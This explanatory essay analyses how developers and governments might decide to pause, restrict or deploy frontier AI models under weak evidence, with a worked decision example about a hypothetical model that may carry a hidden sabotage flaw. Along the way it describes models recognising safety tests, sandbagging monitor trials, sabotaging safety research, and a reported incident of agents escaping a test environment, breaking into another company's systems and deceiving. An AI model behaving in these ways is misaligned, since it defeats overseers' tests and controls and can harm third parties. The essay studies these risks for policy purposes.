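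GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Under this arrangement, an assessor who discovered in May that a safety test was unreliable could raise the problem without waiting for an August report.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo Research has a stake in the idea, since it now does this kind of work for OpenAI. The proposal would still fit with separating the two judgments. Assessors could rate the evidence for each claim, and executives would then have to explain their decision with those ratings public. Apollo Research also warns that assessments may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight. Under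 version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead even when a reviewer finds the evidence inadequate.

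## Does weak evidence favour pausing or carrying on?

A reviewer can find a company's safety evidence inadequate without settling whether the company should stop. When evidence is weak, GRADE usually defaults to a conditional recommendation, but that is no use for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the people it endangers cannot opt out. Developers and governments need another default, and they disagree about whether it should be to stop or carry on.

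### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Its writing group included Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who elsewhere give different answers to the dilemma.

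Waiting helps only if it produces better evidence, and it may not. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A government that waits a year for clearer test results could end up knowing less about the newest models than it knows about today's.

How much a pause would help also depends on the kind of problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems on which scientists have no consensus, problems where AI safety practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but haven't done it properly. A few weeks may be enough to repair a filter that was not running, but would do little to establish whether a model's good behaviour in tests predicts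 its behaviour elsewhere, since researchers don't yet agree on how to find out.

### Who has to prove what

The main argument for leaning towards a pause comes from the precautionary principle, which began in environmental law. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't determine what to do. In 1998, a group of scientists and campaigners at Wingspread, Wisconsin, drew up a stronger version that places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

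When the evidence is too weak to show whether a model is safe, the burden of proof determines whether the developer must pause. Suppose testers discover that a model recognises their main safety test, so passing it is now weak evidence of safety. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, it can no longer do so and must stop. The developer can carry on if critics have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the discovery brings them no closer to proving it. Both sides may agree entirely about how weak the evidence is.

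There are good reasons to put the burden on developers, who have the models, the test results and the money to investigate. They also collect the revenue, while many of the people at risk get little from the product so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

Another reason to pause is that a company can release a delayed model later, but nobody can undo a global catastrophe. Delay can cause permanent losses too. If a model would have helped find a drug, some patients will die before the drug arrives. Irreversibility therefore favours waiting only when the permanent losses from going ahead are much larger, or much more likely, than those from delay.

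Medicine puts this burden on drug companies, which must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. The rule works because a company can run a trial that meets it. No existing test could prove that a highly capable model will behave well outside the test, so an unqualified burden of proof would amount to a ban. A workable rule has to state what evidence would be enough. Anthropic does not define its own standard, a "strong argument" for safety, but thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

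### Why a high bar favours inaction

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. And a system that has not yet failed produces only reassuring data, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it broke apart during its tenth launch in 1986.

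Industries have used the demand for proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also quote Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting strong evidence, which is a different fault from hesitating over weak evidence. The climate case is closer to the AI one, because scientists in 1990 expected warming but could not yet confidently attribute the observed rise in temperature to human activity. But both warnings proved right, and a fair test would also include false alarms.

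Saccharin is one example of a false alarm. In 1977 US regulators proposed banning the sweetener because studies had linked it to bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label, which it dropped in 2000 after researchers concluded that the cancers in rats arose in a way that did not apply to people. The false alarm did consumers fairly little harm because the precaution was only a label.

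The saccharin case supports the distinction between substantive and process regulation, which is probably the most useful part of the paper by Casper and colleagues. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. Poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 aims for such rules, including registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

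Critics might object that these rules are burdensome or will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the major developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. They add that if the reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information in them persuaded policymakers. The second reply is convincing. The first doesn't apply to developers that have made no such promises, although the rules would still usually burden them less than a ban would.

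In GRADE's terms, a reporting rule is a good candidate for a strong recommendation based on weak evidence, because people would regret it little if the danger turned out not to be real. This argument does not settle whether weak evidence can also justify a pause, which is a substantive measure.

### What precaution can cost

The paper's main target is a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. This closely resembles GRADE's usual rule that strong advice needs good evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reports, but Casper and colleagues complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in these.

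Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry affiliations. The article later added a general note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers need to know about such interests when they have to take an author's word for something. The interests matter less for an argument about standards of evidence, which readers can assess for themselves.

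Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but worry that preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself and blocks progress. They mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If they are right about the cars, the evidence of safety is good, so the example is little help in deciding what to do when evidence is weak. It does show that people may keep a precaution after the original reason for it has gone.

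A precaution can also target the wrong risk. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case restricting one of them may achieve little. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence today and want it to become central. For example, DNA-synthesis companies could screen orders more carefully, and organisations could fix flaws in their software sooner. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none, so adopting them doesn't require settling how dangerous a particular model is.

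Resilience cannot fully replace slowing down. It takes time to build, and a delay could provide that time. It also offers little protection against harm that begins inside an AI company, such as a model sabotaging the research meant to make its successors safe.

Both camps want better evidence, but they disagree about what counts as better. Kapoor and colleagues published their essay on 10 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, which suggested that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic was judging the expected pace of its research as a whole, while Kapoor and colleagues were testing whether agents could carry out long, messy projects. A government that saw only one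 of these conclusions could badly misjudge the need to slow down.

Reporting rules would make such mistakes less likely, and few people in this debate oppose them in principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

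### If one developer stops alone

Anthropic has another argument against committing to pause, which would apply even if everyone agreed that its models were risky. The total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused to add safeguards and the others carried on without them, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

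This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone ends up worse off when each party does what is best for itself. These invented figures show how it could work with three developers.

| What the developers do | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| All three carry on | 10% |
| The most careful one stops and the others carry on | 11% |
| All three stop until their safeguards are ready | 3% |

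On these figures, the careful developer is right that stopping alone would make matters worse, but that does not make a 10% risk acceptable. Its argument supports pressing for a joint pause. Until there is one, every developer that considers itself the careful one can use the same argument to carry on. Anthropic accepts part of this point and promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies on that comparison when the industry-wide risk is high, it must also report what it has done to encourage regulation.

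The result changes if a lone pause might persuade the others to stop. Let q be the chance that both follow. The chance of catastrophe after a lone pause is then 3q + 11(1 − q) per cent, which is below 10 per cent when q is above one in eight.

Nobody has good evidence about q. Defenders of carrying on think it is low, because rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. They also expect a lone pause to look like a false alarm, because a developer may become unable to show that its models are safe long before anyone can show that they are dangerous. They add that a leading company has more influence over a joint slowdown than one that has dropped out. One reply is that a warning is more believable from a company that has given something up. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some training in the autumn of 2026, but it is too early to tell how much their rivals gained.

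The 11% is just as uncertain, because it depends on predictions about how competitors would behave and how much safety research would be lost. A company that demands strong evidence of danger before it will pause should apply the same standard to the claim that pausing is dangerous, especially since that claim is convenient for the company.

The collective-action argument is much weaker against steps smaller than a pause. A company that filters or withholds one product can keep developing and studying advanced models, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. The argument also doesn't rule out every pause by a single company. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases its commitments don't cover.

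Unlike a single developer, a government can stop every developer in its own country at once, but developers in other countries could carry on. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a September 2026 discussion at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, competition between developers and between the United States and China makes a simple pause increasingly difficult to imagine. That is a reason to doubt that a joint pause will happen, but it is not evidence that one would do harm.

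### How plausible must a catastrophe be?

A precautionary rule needs a threshold of plausibility, because someone can imagine almost any action leading to catastrophe. Suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives, but someone fears that it could kill all eight billion people. The break-even probability is 1,000 divided by eight billion, or one in eight million. No safety test could show that the chance is lower than that, so the model would never be released. The same reasoning would forbid withholding the model, because someone else can imagine that it would have found the cure for a plague that ends humanity.

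Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks). They say these estimates are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. But without such data, nobody can say with confidence that the risk is small either.

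The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed a narrower precautionary principle for cases like this. He rejects strong versions because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids everything. But when the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them, he would lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad (the maximin rule), while still weighing the precaution's drawbacks and any new risks it creates. This limits the principle to serious cases, but people still have to decide which worst outcomes are realistic enough to count.

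In its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission said that officials should identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the science as completely as possible before invoking the principle. The evaluation doesn't have to prove the danger, but it must give reasonable grounds for concern. Any measures should be proportionate, consistent with those taken in similar cases, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Officials should review the measures as new evidence appears, and can make someone responsible for producing that evidence.

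The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 would probably not have met these conditions. Officials published no evaluation, set no date for a review and reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

A reasonable threshold for AI would require a specific account of how the system could cause the catastrophe, with evidence for at least some of the steps. The fear that a model will help someone make a known biological weapon meets this threshold, because testers have measured relevant abilities and know who might misuse them. Nobody can describe how a chess program would end civilisation, so that fear doesn't meet it.

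Loss of control over AI is a harder case, but there is now some evidence for parts of it. The Stanford panel discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The computer scientist Diyi Yang said that hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period. Rob Reich, a political scientist, was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception. He told Stanford HAI that this, combined with the lack of a mature science of how such models behave, gave "genuine cause for concern".

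Reich combined two kinds of reason. The apparent deception is evidence that one step towards a loss of control can happen, although it doesn't show that the agents would cause a catastrophe. The immaturity of the science is only a lack of reassurance, which would not meet the threshold alone.

Any threshold that relies on observed steps could miss a danger that gives no early signs, which is one of the biases Casper and colleagues warn about. A panel can reduce this problem by accepting an explicit theoretical argument in place of an observation, and by requiring less evidence for less burdensome precautions. A theoretical argument might be enough to justify incident reports, while a long halt to development should require evidence that more of the steps can happen.

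### Catastrophe on both sides

Sometimes either choice could plausibly lead to catastrophe. GRADE's exceptions for life-threatening illness and catastrophic harm can conflict in the same way. For example, an AI model might help find treatments during a deadly epidemic but also help someone start another.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a precaution should be proportionate, which he divides into two requirements. The first, consistency, is that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. The second, efficiency, is that people should choose the least costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

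Under a principle of avoiding any action that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, a developer must stop training a dangerous model. But if stopping alone could also plausibly give a reckless rival the lead, the same principle forbids stopping. The next table applies the consistency test to four precautions.

| Precaution | How it might contribute to a catastrophe | Is it consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
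| One developer stops all development | Less careful developers take the lead | No, if this fear meets the threshold |
| All leading developers stop together | Secret projects continue, or work on defences stops as well | Depends on enforcement and on what work may continue |
| A developer limits one model to vetted users | Some defenders go without a tool that attackers may get elsewhere | Usually |
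| Developers report tests and incidents to a regulator | A leak gives attackers useful details | Yes, if the regulator keeps them secure |

The answers depend on the threshold for counting a fear as evidence, so people must apply the same threshold to both sides. A developer that counts the fear of a reckless rival because it sounds plausible has to count the fear of its own model if that also sounds plausible. If it insists on observed steps, it has to look for them in both cases.

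Of GRADE's two exceptions, the one for life-threatening illness applies to someone already in grave danger, such as a patient in hospital with avian influenza. A healthy person has no similar reason to take a drug that might kill him. Most uses of a new AI model offer improvements to people who are not in immediate danger, so if the evidence of catastrophic harm meets the threshold, the case for withholding the model is usually stronger than the case for releasing it. This changes if the danger already exists without the new model. If attackers already have a similar tool, defenders may need the model urgently, as the influenza patient needs oseltamivir.

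Limited access can then deal with both dangers. Releasing a hacking-capable model only to trusted defenders gives them time to repair software while keeping the model from most attackers. This passes Steel's consistency test more easily than halting all development, and it sacrifices less.

A full pause is justified when limited access would leave too much danger and the pause would reduce that danger. The developer must also name the test or repair it needs the time for. Otherwise its executives will have the same weak evidence when they decide whether to end the pause.

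## What would such a decision look like, worked through with numbers?

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose AI model and must decide what to do with it from 1 January to 31 March. It can deploy the model fully, deploy it with safeguards, or pause. All the numbers about the company and the model are invented.

Full deployment is worth 100 units over the quarter, counting everyone it affects. A catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm, equal to the value of 2,500 years of full deployment. Full deployment therefore breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 100/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000.

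The safeguard is a monitoring system that holds back suspicious actions until a person approves them. In trials it stopped 95% of harmful actions, which cuts the risk to one-twentieth. The delays make the model less useful, so deployment with safeguards is worth only 60 units. A pause is worth 0, assuming rivals behave the same whether or not the company pauses.

### The risk before and after the finding

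The company fears that the model has a hidden flaw that would lead it to sabotage important systems. It found such a flaw in one of its ten earlier models and believes it has fixed the cause. If the fix worked, the only remaining risk is ordinary misuse, which has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe during the quarter. If the fix failed, about one in ten models trained this way would have the flaw, and experts estimate that a flawed model has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a quarter.

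The new model passed a test that the company thought only one flawed model in a hundred would pass. That lowered the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 0.1%, even if the fix had failed. The highest plausible chance of catastrophe was therefore 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000.

Full deployment now yielded 100 − 0.1 = +99.9 at the low end of the risk range and 100 − 10 = +90 at the high end. Safeguards yielded about +60 at both ends, and a pause yielded 0. Full deployment was better than the other two options at every point in the range, so a strong recommendation to deploy fully was sound. The other two options were "dominated", and Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers agree on discarding dominated options.

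Then a researcher discovers that the model recognises the test. A flawed model could behave well during the test, so passing is no longer evidence of safety. The chance of a flaw if the fix failed goes back up to 10%, and the highest plausible chance of catastrophe rises to 10% × 1%, or 1 in 1,000. The lowest plausible chance stays at 1 in 10 million, because the discovery gives no reason to think the fix failed.

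### Comparing the three options

At a risk of 1 in 1,000, full deployment has an expected loss of 1,000 units, so its net value is 100 − 1,000 = −900. Safeguards reduce the expected loss to 50 units, so their net value is 60 − 50 = +10. As before, an option's regret is its shortfall from the best option at the same level of risk.

| Option | Value if the fix worked (regret) | Value if the fix failed (regret) | Largest regret |
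| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy fully | +99.9 (0) | −900 (910) | 910 |
| Deploy with safeguards | About +60 (40) | +10 (0) | About 40 |
| Pause | 0 (99.9) | 0 (10) | 99.9 |

Safeguards have the smallest maximum regret. Intermediate levels of risk don't change this, because each option's regret is largest at one end of the range.

Maximin also selects safeguards, since their worst result is +10, compared with 0 for a pause and −900 for full deployment. Manski warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two rules agree only in special cases. Here they would disagree if the highest plausible risk were 1 in 500. Safeguards would then yield 60 − 100 = −40 at worst, so maximin would select a pause. Minimax regret would still select safeguards, whose largest regret would be 40, compared with 99.9 for a pause.

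Under minimax regret, the decision changes to a pause only if the highest plausible risk exceeds about 1 in 313, which would require 32% of models trained this way to have the flaw, instead of 10%. The company can't dismiss that possibility after testing only ten earlier models, because if the true share were 32%, it would still have found at most one flawed model among the ten about 12% of the time.

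The assumed loss from a catastrophe is also a guess. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses the problem of a regulator who greatly overestimates how likely or severe an AI catastrophe would be. If the true loss were 100,000 units, a tenth of the assumed figure, safeguards would still have the smallest maximum regret (40, against 55 for full deployment and 100 for a pause). If it were ten times the assumed figure, a pause would be the better choice. In this example, underestimating the loss is a more serious mistake than overestimating it.

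The result also depends on what counts as a loss. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies minimax regret to safety work on advanced AI under 13 sets of assumptions about the technology, and measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability. If the company measured regret that way, a pause would always rank best, because lost benefits would not count. The paper accounts for costs separately, by considering only plans that meet a budget and a deadline.

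### Rating a modelled estimate

Nobody has observed the catastrophe in question, so the company calculated its range by multiplying several inputs. In health research, even an equation that simple counts as a model. *GRADE Guidelines 30*, by Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, explains how to rate the certainty of such estimates, following a 2017 workshop with modellers from many health fields.

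They recommend first describing the ideal model for the question, so that its design doesn't depend on which data are available. The panel then rates the evidence for each input. The overall rating can be no higher than the lowest rating among the inputs that noticeably affect the result. In some cases, a panel can instead use the lowest rating among the inputs that could change the decision.

| Input | Value | Evidence | Certainty after the finding |
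| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of models with the flaw | 0 to 10% | One flawed model in ten, and an untested fix | Very low |
| Chance that a flawed model causes a catastrophe | At most 1% | Expert judgment | Low |
| Chance of catastrophe from ordinary misuse | 1 in 10 million | Experience with earlier models | Low |
| Harmful actions that the monitor stops | 95% | Trials with human experts as attackers | Moderate |

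If the estimate for ordinary misuse were ten times higher, full deployment would yield +99 instead of +99.9 at the low end of the range, and the choice would be the same. The choice depends heavily on the share of flawed models, so the overall certainty is very low.

Before the finding, the weakest important input was the experts' 1% estimate, which had low certainty. But that estimate could have been four times as high without changing the decision, because full deployment is better than safeguards whenever the risk is below about 1 in 24,000. So if the panel rated the test as moderate evidence, it could rate the evidence for its decision as moderate too.

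The usual reasons for lowering a rating also apply to models. Evidence from earlier AI models is indirect because the new one may differ from them. If staff produced several risk estimates and showed the panel only the most reassuring, that would be the equivalent of publication bias. Brozek and colleagues also warn against counting one model several times because different studies have used it. Three reassuring estimates that all rely on the same compromised test should likewise count as one.

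Researchers have used this approach for breast cancer screening and for estimates of how common back pain and arthritis are. The screening review, *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, started its rating from the lowest certainty among the main inputs. Doctors see these diseases every day, so researchers can check the models' results against real cases, which they can't do for an unprecedented catastrophe. Brozek and colleagues also acknowledge that detailed criteria for rating models still need work.

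### If the finding undercuts the safeguards too

The evidence for the monitor has held up because human experts supplied the harmful actions in its trials. If the company had instead asked the model to attempt them, a model that recognised the trial could have made clumsy attempts there and skilful ones in real use. The 95% figure would then be unreliable for the same reason as the safety test, and the monitor might offer no protection.

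Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much such shared weaknesses matter. Suppose a developer has ten protections, each with a 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, because nine of the ten then add nothing.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended, and found that three methods that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three depend on people or other AI systems judging a model's answers, so they may fail if judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out safety tests and monitoring. But the invented company's test and monitor could also share weaknesses, and the company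 treated them as separate protections.

If the fix failed and the monitor does nothing, deployment with safeguards yields 60 − 1,000 = −940.

| Option | Fix worked | Fix failed, monitor works | Fix failed, monitor does nothing | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy fully | +99.9 (regret 0) | −900 (regret 910) | −900 (regret 900) | 910 |
| Deploy with safeguards | About +60 (regret 40) | +10 (regret 0) | −940 (regret 940) | 940 |
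| Pause | 0 (regret 99.9) | 0 (regret 10) | 0 (regret 0) | 99.9 |

A pause now has by far the smallest maximum regret. Safeguards have the largest because a monitor that prevents nothing still costs 40 units. If the company *knew* the monitor did nothing, full deployment would dominate safeguards.

The monitor does not need to be as good as the company first thought. If it reliably stopped 84% of harmful actions, the expected loss at the high end of the range would be 16% of 1,000, or 160 units. Subtracting the 60 units of benefit leaves a net loss of 100 units, about the same as the largest regret from a pause. So the company should use the pause to test whether the monitor stops more than 84% of harmful actions, with human experts or unrelated AI models as the attackers. It could also add a protection that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, such as cutting off the model's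 internet access.

### What expected value would recommend

A panel that maximises expected value needs a probability that the fix failed. In the next table, the panel states that probability in advance and uses it to average the results.

| Chance that the fix failed | Deploy fully | Safeguards, if the monitor works | Safeguards, if it does nothing | Pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +89.9 | +59.5 | +49.9 | 0 |
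| 5% | +49.9 | +57.5 | +9.9 | 0 |
| 50% | −400 | +35 | −440 | 0 |

For example, at a 5% chance that the fix failed, the expected loss from full deployment is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 50.1 units, which leaves a net value of +49.9. If the monitor works, this panel would choose full deployment when the chance that the fix failed is below about 4% and safeguards when it is higher, but it would never pause.

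The two rules differ most when the monitor may do nothing. A panel that puts the chance of a failed fix at 5% and expects the monitor to be useless would deploy fully, whereas under minimax regret it would pause. It would deploy because ineffective safeguards are a waste and a 95% chance of gaining 99.9 units outweighs a 5% chance of losing 900. That reasoning is valid if the 5% is sound. But the company has never tested the fix, so an estimate of 15% would be just as defensible, and a panel that used it would pause.

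Dominitz and Manski write that no decision rule is best in every situation, and that the choice can change markedly depending on which possibilities the decision maker considers. They warn against ignoring credible possibilities, but also against a "nihilist" attitude that disregards credible information. The panel would make the first mistake if it assumed that the fix worked, and the second if it ignored the company's work on the fix.

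Official risk limits can contain the same ambiguity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers might compare the limit with either the average estimate of the extra help a model gives or the upper end of the estimated range. If a regulator set the limit for this company at 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a failed fix were 5%, the model would pass on its average risk of about 1 in 20,000 but fail on the upper end of 1 in 1,000.

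### Who are "all informed people"?

In medicine, a recommendation is strong when informed people agree with it, and those people are usually the patients, who receive both the benefit and the harm. Schünemann and colleagues describe them more broadly as "those affected" by the recommendation, a group that for an AI model includes many people who never use it.

Suppose the company and its customers get 90% of the benefit but would suffer only 10% of the loss from a catastrophe.

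| | Company and customers | Everyone else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of full deployment | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Loss in a catastrophe | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Break-even risk for full deployment | About 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Full deployment if the fix failed | −10 | −890 | −900 |
| Safeguards if the fix failed | +49 | −39 | +10 |

If the risk were 1 in 2,000, full deployment would be worth +40 to the company and its customers and −440 to everyone else. A survey of informed customers might find almost unanimous support for full deployment, but a panel that called its recommendation strong on that basis would have left out the people with the most to lose.

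The person who makes the decision may have different interests again. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a 2023 robotaxi accident in San Francisco that happened about a week after a favourable safety analysis and led to the withdrawal of Cruise's entire fleet. The paper argues that using AI can be a bad choice for those who decide to use it even when it clearly benefits the people it is meant to serve. In the invented case, the danger is the reverse, because the company keeps the revenue while others bear most of the risk.

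One remedy is to ask what a well-informed person would choose if she didn't know whether she would be a customer or an outsider. This is the same as using the totals, as the earlier tables do. It treats everyone's losses equally but lets large gains for customers outweigh smaller losses for others. A stricter test is whether the outsiders would agree. With safeguards, they lose 39 units if the fix failed and gain about 6 if it worked, so many could reasonably prefer a pause. The company could offer them something in return, such as money for public defences against sabotage, but it could not compensate people who had died.

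Outsiders would agree much more readily on choosing safeguards over full deployment. They would give up at most 4 units of benefit to avoid a possible extra loss of 851. Customers would give up at most 36 units to avoid a possible extra loss of 59, so some of them would object. If outsiders far outnumber customers, almost everyone affected would choose safeguards over full deployment.

Who sits on the panel matters for the same reason. Hilton Boon and colleagues give the example of transport officials, who may not regard breathing problems as critical when weighing them against journey times in traffic policy. A panel made up only of the company's staff might treat outsiders' losses in a similar way. Even when a panel represents everyone, its members may disagree, so it should publish the values it used. Andrews and colleagues describe two panels that used the same trial to choose between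 aspirin and the more expensive drug clopidogrel. The stroke panel placed a high value on preventing a few more strokes and recommended clopidogrel, while the panel on diseased leg arteries placed a high value on avoiding a large expense and recommended aspirin. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate because each panel stated its values.

### The completed table and the recommendation

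This is the Evidence-to-Decision table for the case where the monitor's trials are still reliable. It omits the priority of the problem, which is the same for all three options.

| Criterion | Deploy fully | Deploy with safeguards | Pause for a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | 100 units | 60 units | None |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 million to 1 in 20,000 | None from this model |
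| Certainty about that chance | Very low | Very low | High |
| Values | Many customers would accept the risk, but few outsiders would | People could reasonably disagree | People could reasonably disagree |
| Balance | +99.9 to −900 | About +60 to +10 | 0 |
| Costs | No extra cost | Monitoring and delays, already deducted | Lost sales, already counted |
| Equity | Outsiders bear most of the risk and get little benefit | The same, with much less risk | Customers lose the most |
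| Acceptability | Low once the finding is public | Probably good | Poor among customers and investors |
| Feasibility | Ready now | Ready now | Ready now |

The strength of advice can depend on the alternative, as Andrews and colleagues note. Here the panel can firmly reject full deployment but is less sure about choosing safeguards over a pause, so it needs two recommendations. "Recommend" marks the strong one and "suggest" the conditional one, a convention that many guidelines use:

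> **We recommend deploying with safeguards rather than deploying fully** (strong recommendation, very low certainty about the risk). We rely on the exception for possible catastrophic harm. Removing the safeguards would add a modest, well-measured benefit of 40 units, but the flaw in an earlier model is weak evidence that removing them could contribute to a catastrophe. **We suggest deploying with safeguards rather than pausing** (conditional recommendation, very low certainty about the risk). We count losses to outsiders and customers equally, and we chose the option with the smallest maximum regret. People who put more weight on protecting outsiders, or who think the risk could exceed 1 in 313, could reasonably prefer a pause. Both recommendations expire on 31 March.

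The first recommendation meets even the stricter 2013 version of the exception, if the company has good evidence for the 40 units. It also depends on the flaw in the earlier model, which is the panel's only evidence of harm.

If the monitor's trials were unreliable too, the panel would suggest a pause until new trials show that the monitor stops more than 84% of harmful actions. This recommendation would also be conditional, because people fairly confident in the fix could reasonably prefer to deploy.

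### An expiry date and triggers for review

Some medical panels keep their advice current through living guidelines. *Living systematic reviews* (Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2017) defines these as guidelines whose developers can update each recommendation as soon as relevant new evidence appears, without waiting to revise the whole document. The paper suggests living guidelines for important questions on which research is active and new evidence could plausibly change the advice. The invented decision meets all three conditions.

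How often panels look for new evidence depends on the topic. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* reports that evidence searches for living COVID-19 guidelines ran daily at the height of the pandemic, while those for stroke guidelines run every three months. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 1,182 recommendations from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Half lasted at least 739 days before being updated or withdrawn, but the median for drug recommendations was only 335 days. Advice about an AI model may go out of date even sooner, because leading developers often release new models only months apart.

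NHMRC's *Updating* (2024) advises panels to decide in advance what will trigger a review, and to give each recommendation a "use by" date. Triggers can be dates or events, and the events need not be new evidence about benefits and harms. They can also be new alternatives, changes in people's values or changes in the money available. The invented panel could set these triggers:

| Trigger | Response |
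| --- | --- |
| A test that the model cannot recognise lowers the highest plausible risk below 1 in 24,000 | The panel reconsiders full deployment |
| New evidence raises the highest plausible risk above 1 in 800 | The panel reconsiders a pause |
| The monitor stops fewer than 84% of harmful actions in two trials in a row | The company pauses at once, then the panel meets |
| The monitor stops running for some customers | The company suspends their access until it is running again |
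| The company makes the model more capable, or one of its models causes a serious incident | The panel meets within a week |
| 31 March | Permission to deploy ends unless the panel renews it |

The figures in the first two rows come from the earlier calculations. Full deployment is better than safeguards below about 1 in 24,000, and safeguards do more harm than good above about 1 in 833, which the panel has rounded to 1 in 800.

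Akl and colleagues warn that frequent updates increase the risk of false alarms, which can lead a panel to change its advice and then change it back. Suppose the company tests the monitor every week, and a good monitor has a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck. The chance of at least one false alarm in 13 weeks is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. If the company immediately repeats each failed test, and the errors are independent, the chance that a good monitor fails both tests is 0.25% each week, or about 3% over the quarter. But if the panel sets the threshold for changing its advice too high, it may miss a real change.

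Some recommendations depend on each other. Akl and colleagues give the example of a treatment that makes sense only if doctors first use a certain test, so a panel that changes its advice on the test must also review the treatment. The hypothetical company should likewise link its safety test and its monitor, so that a finding about one triggers a review of the other.

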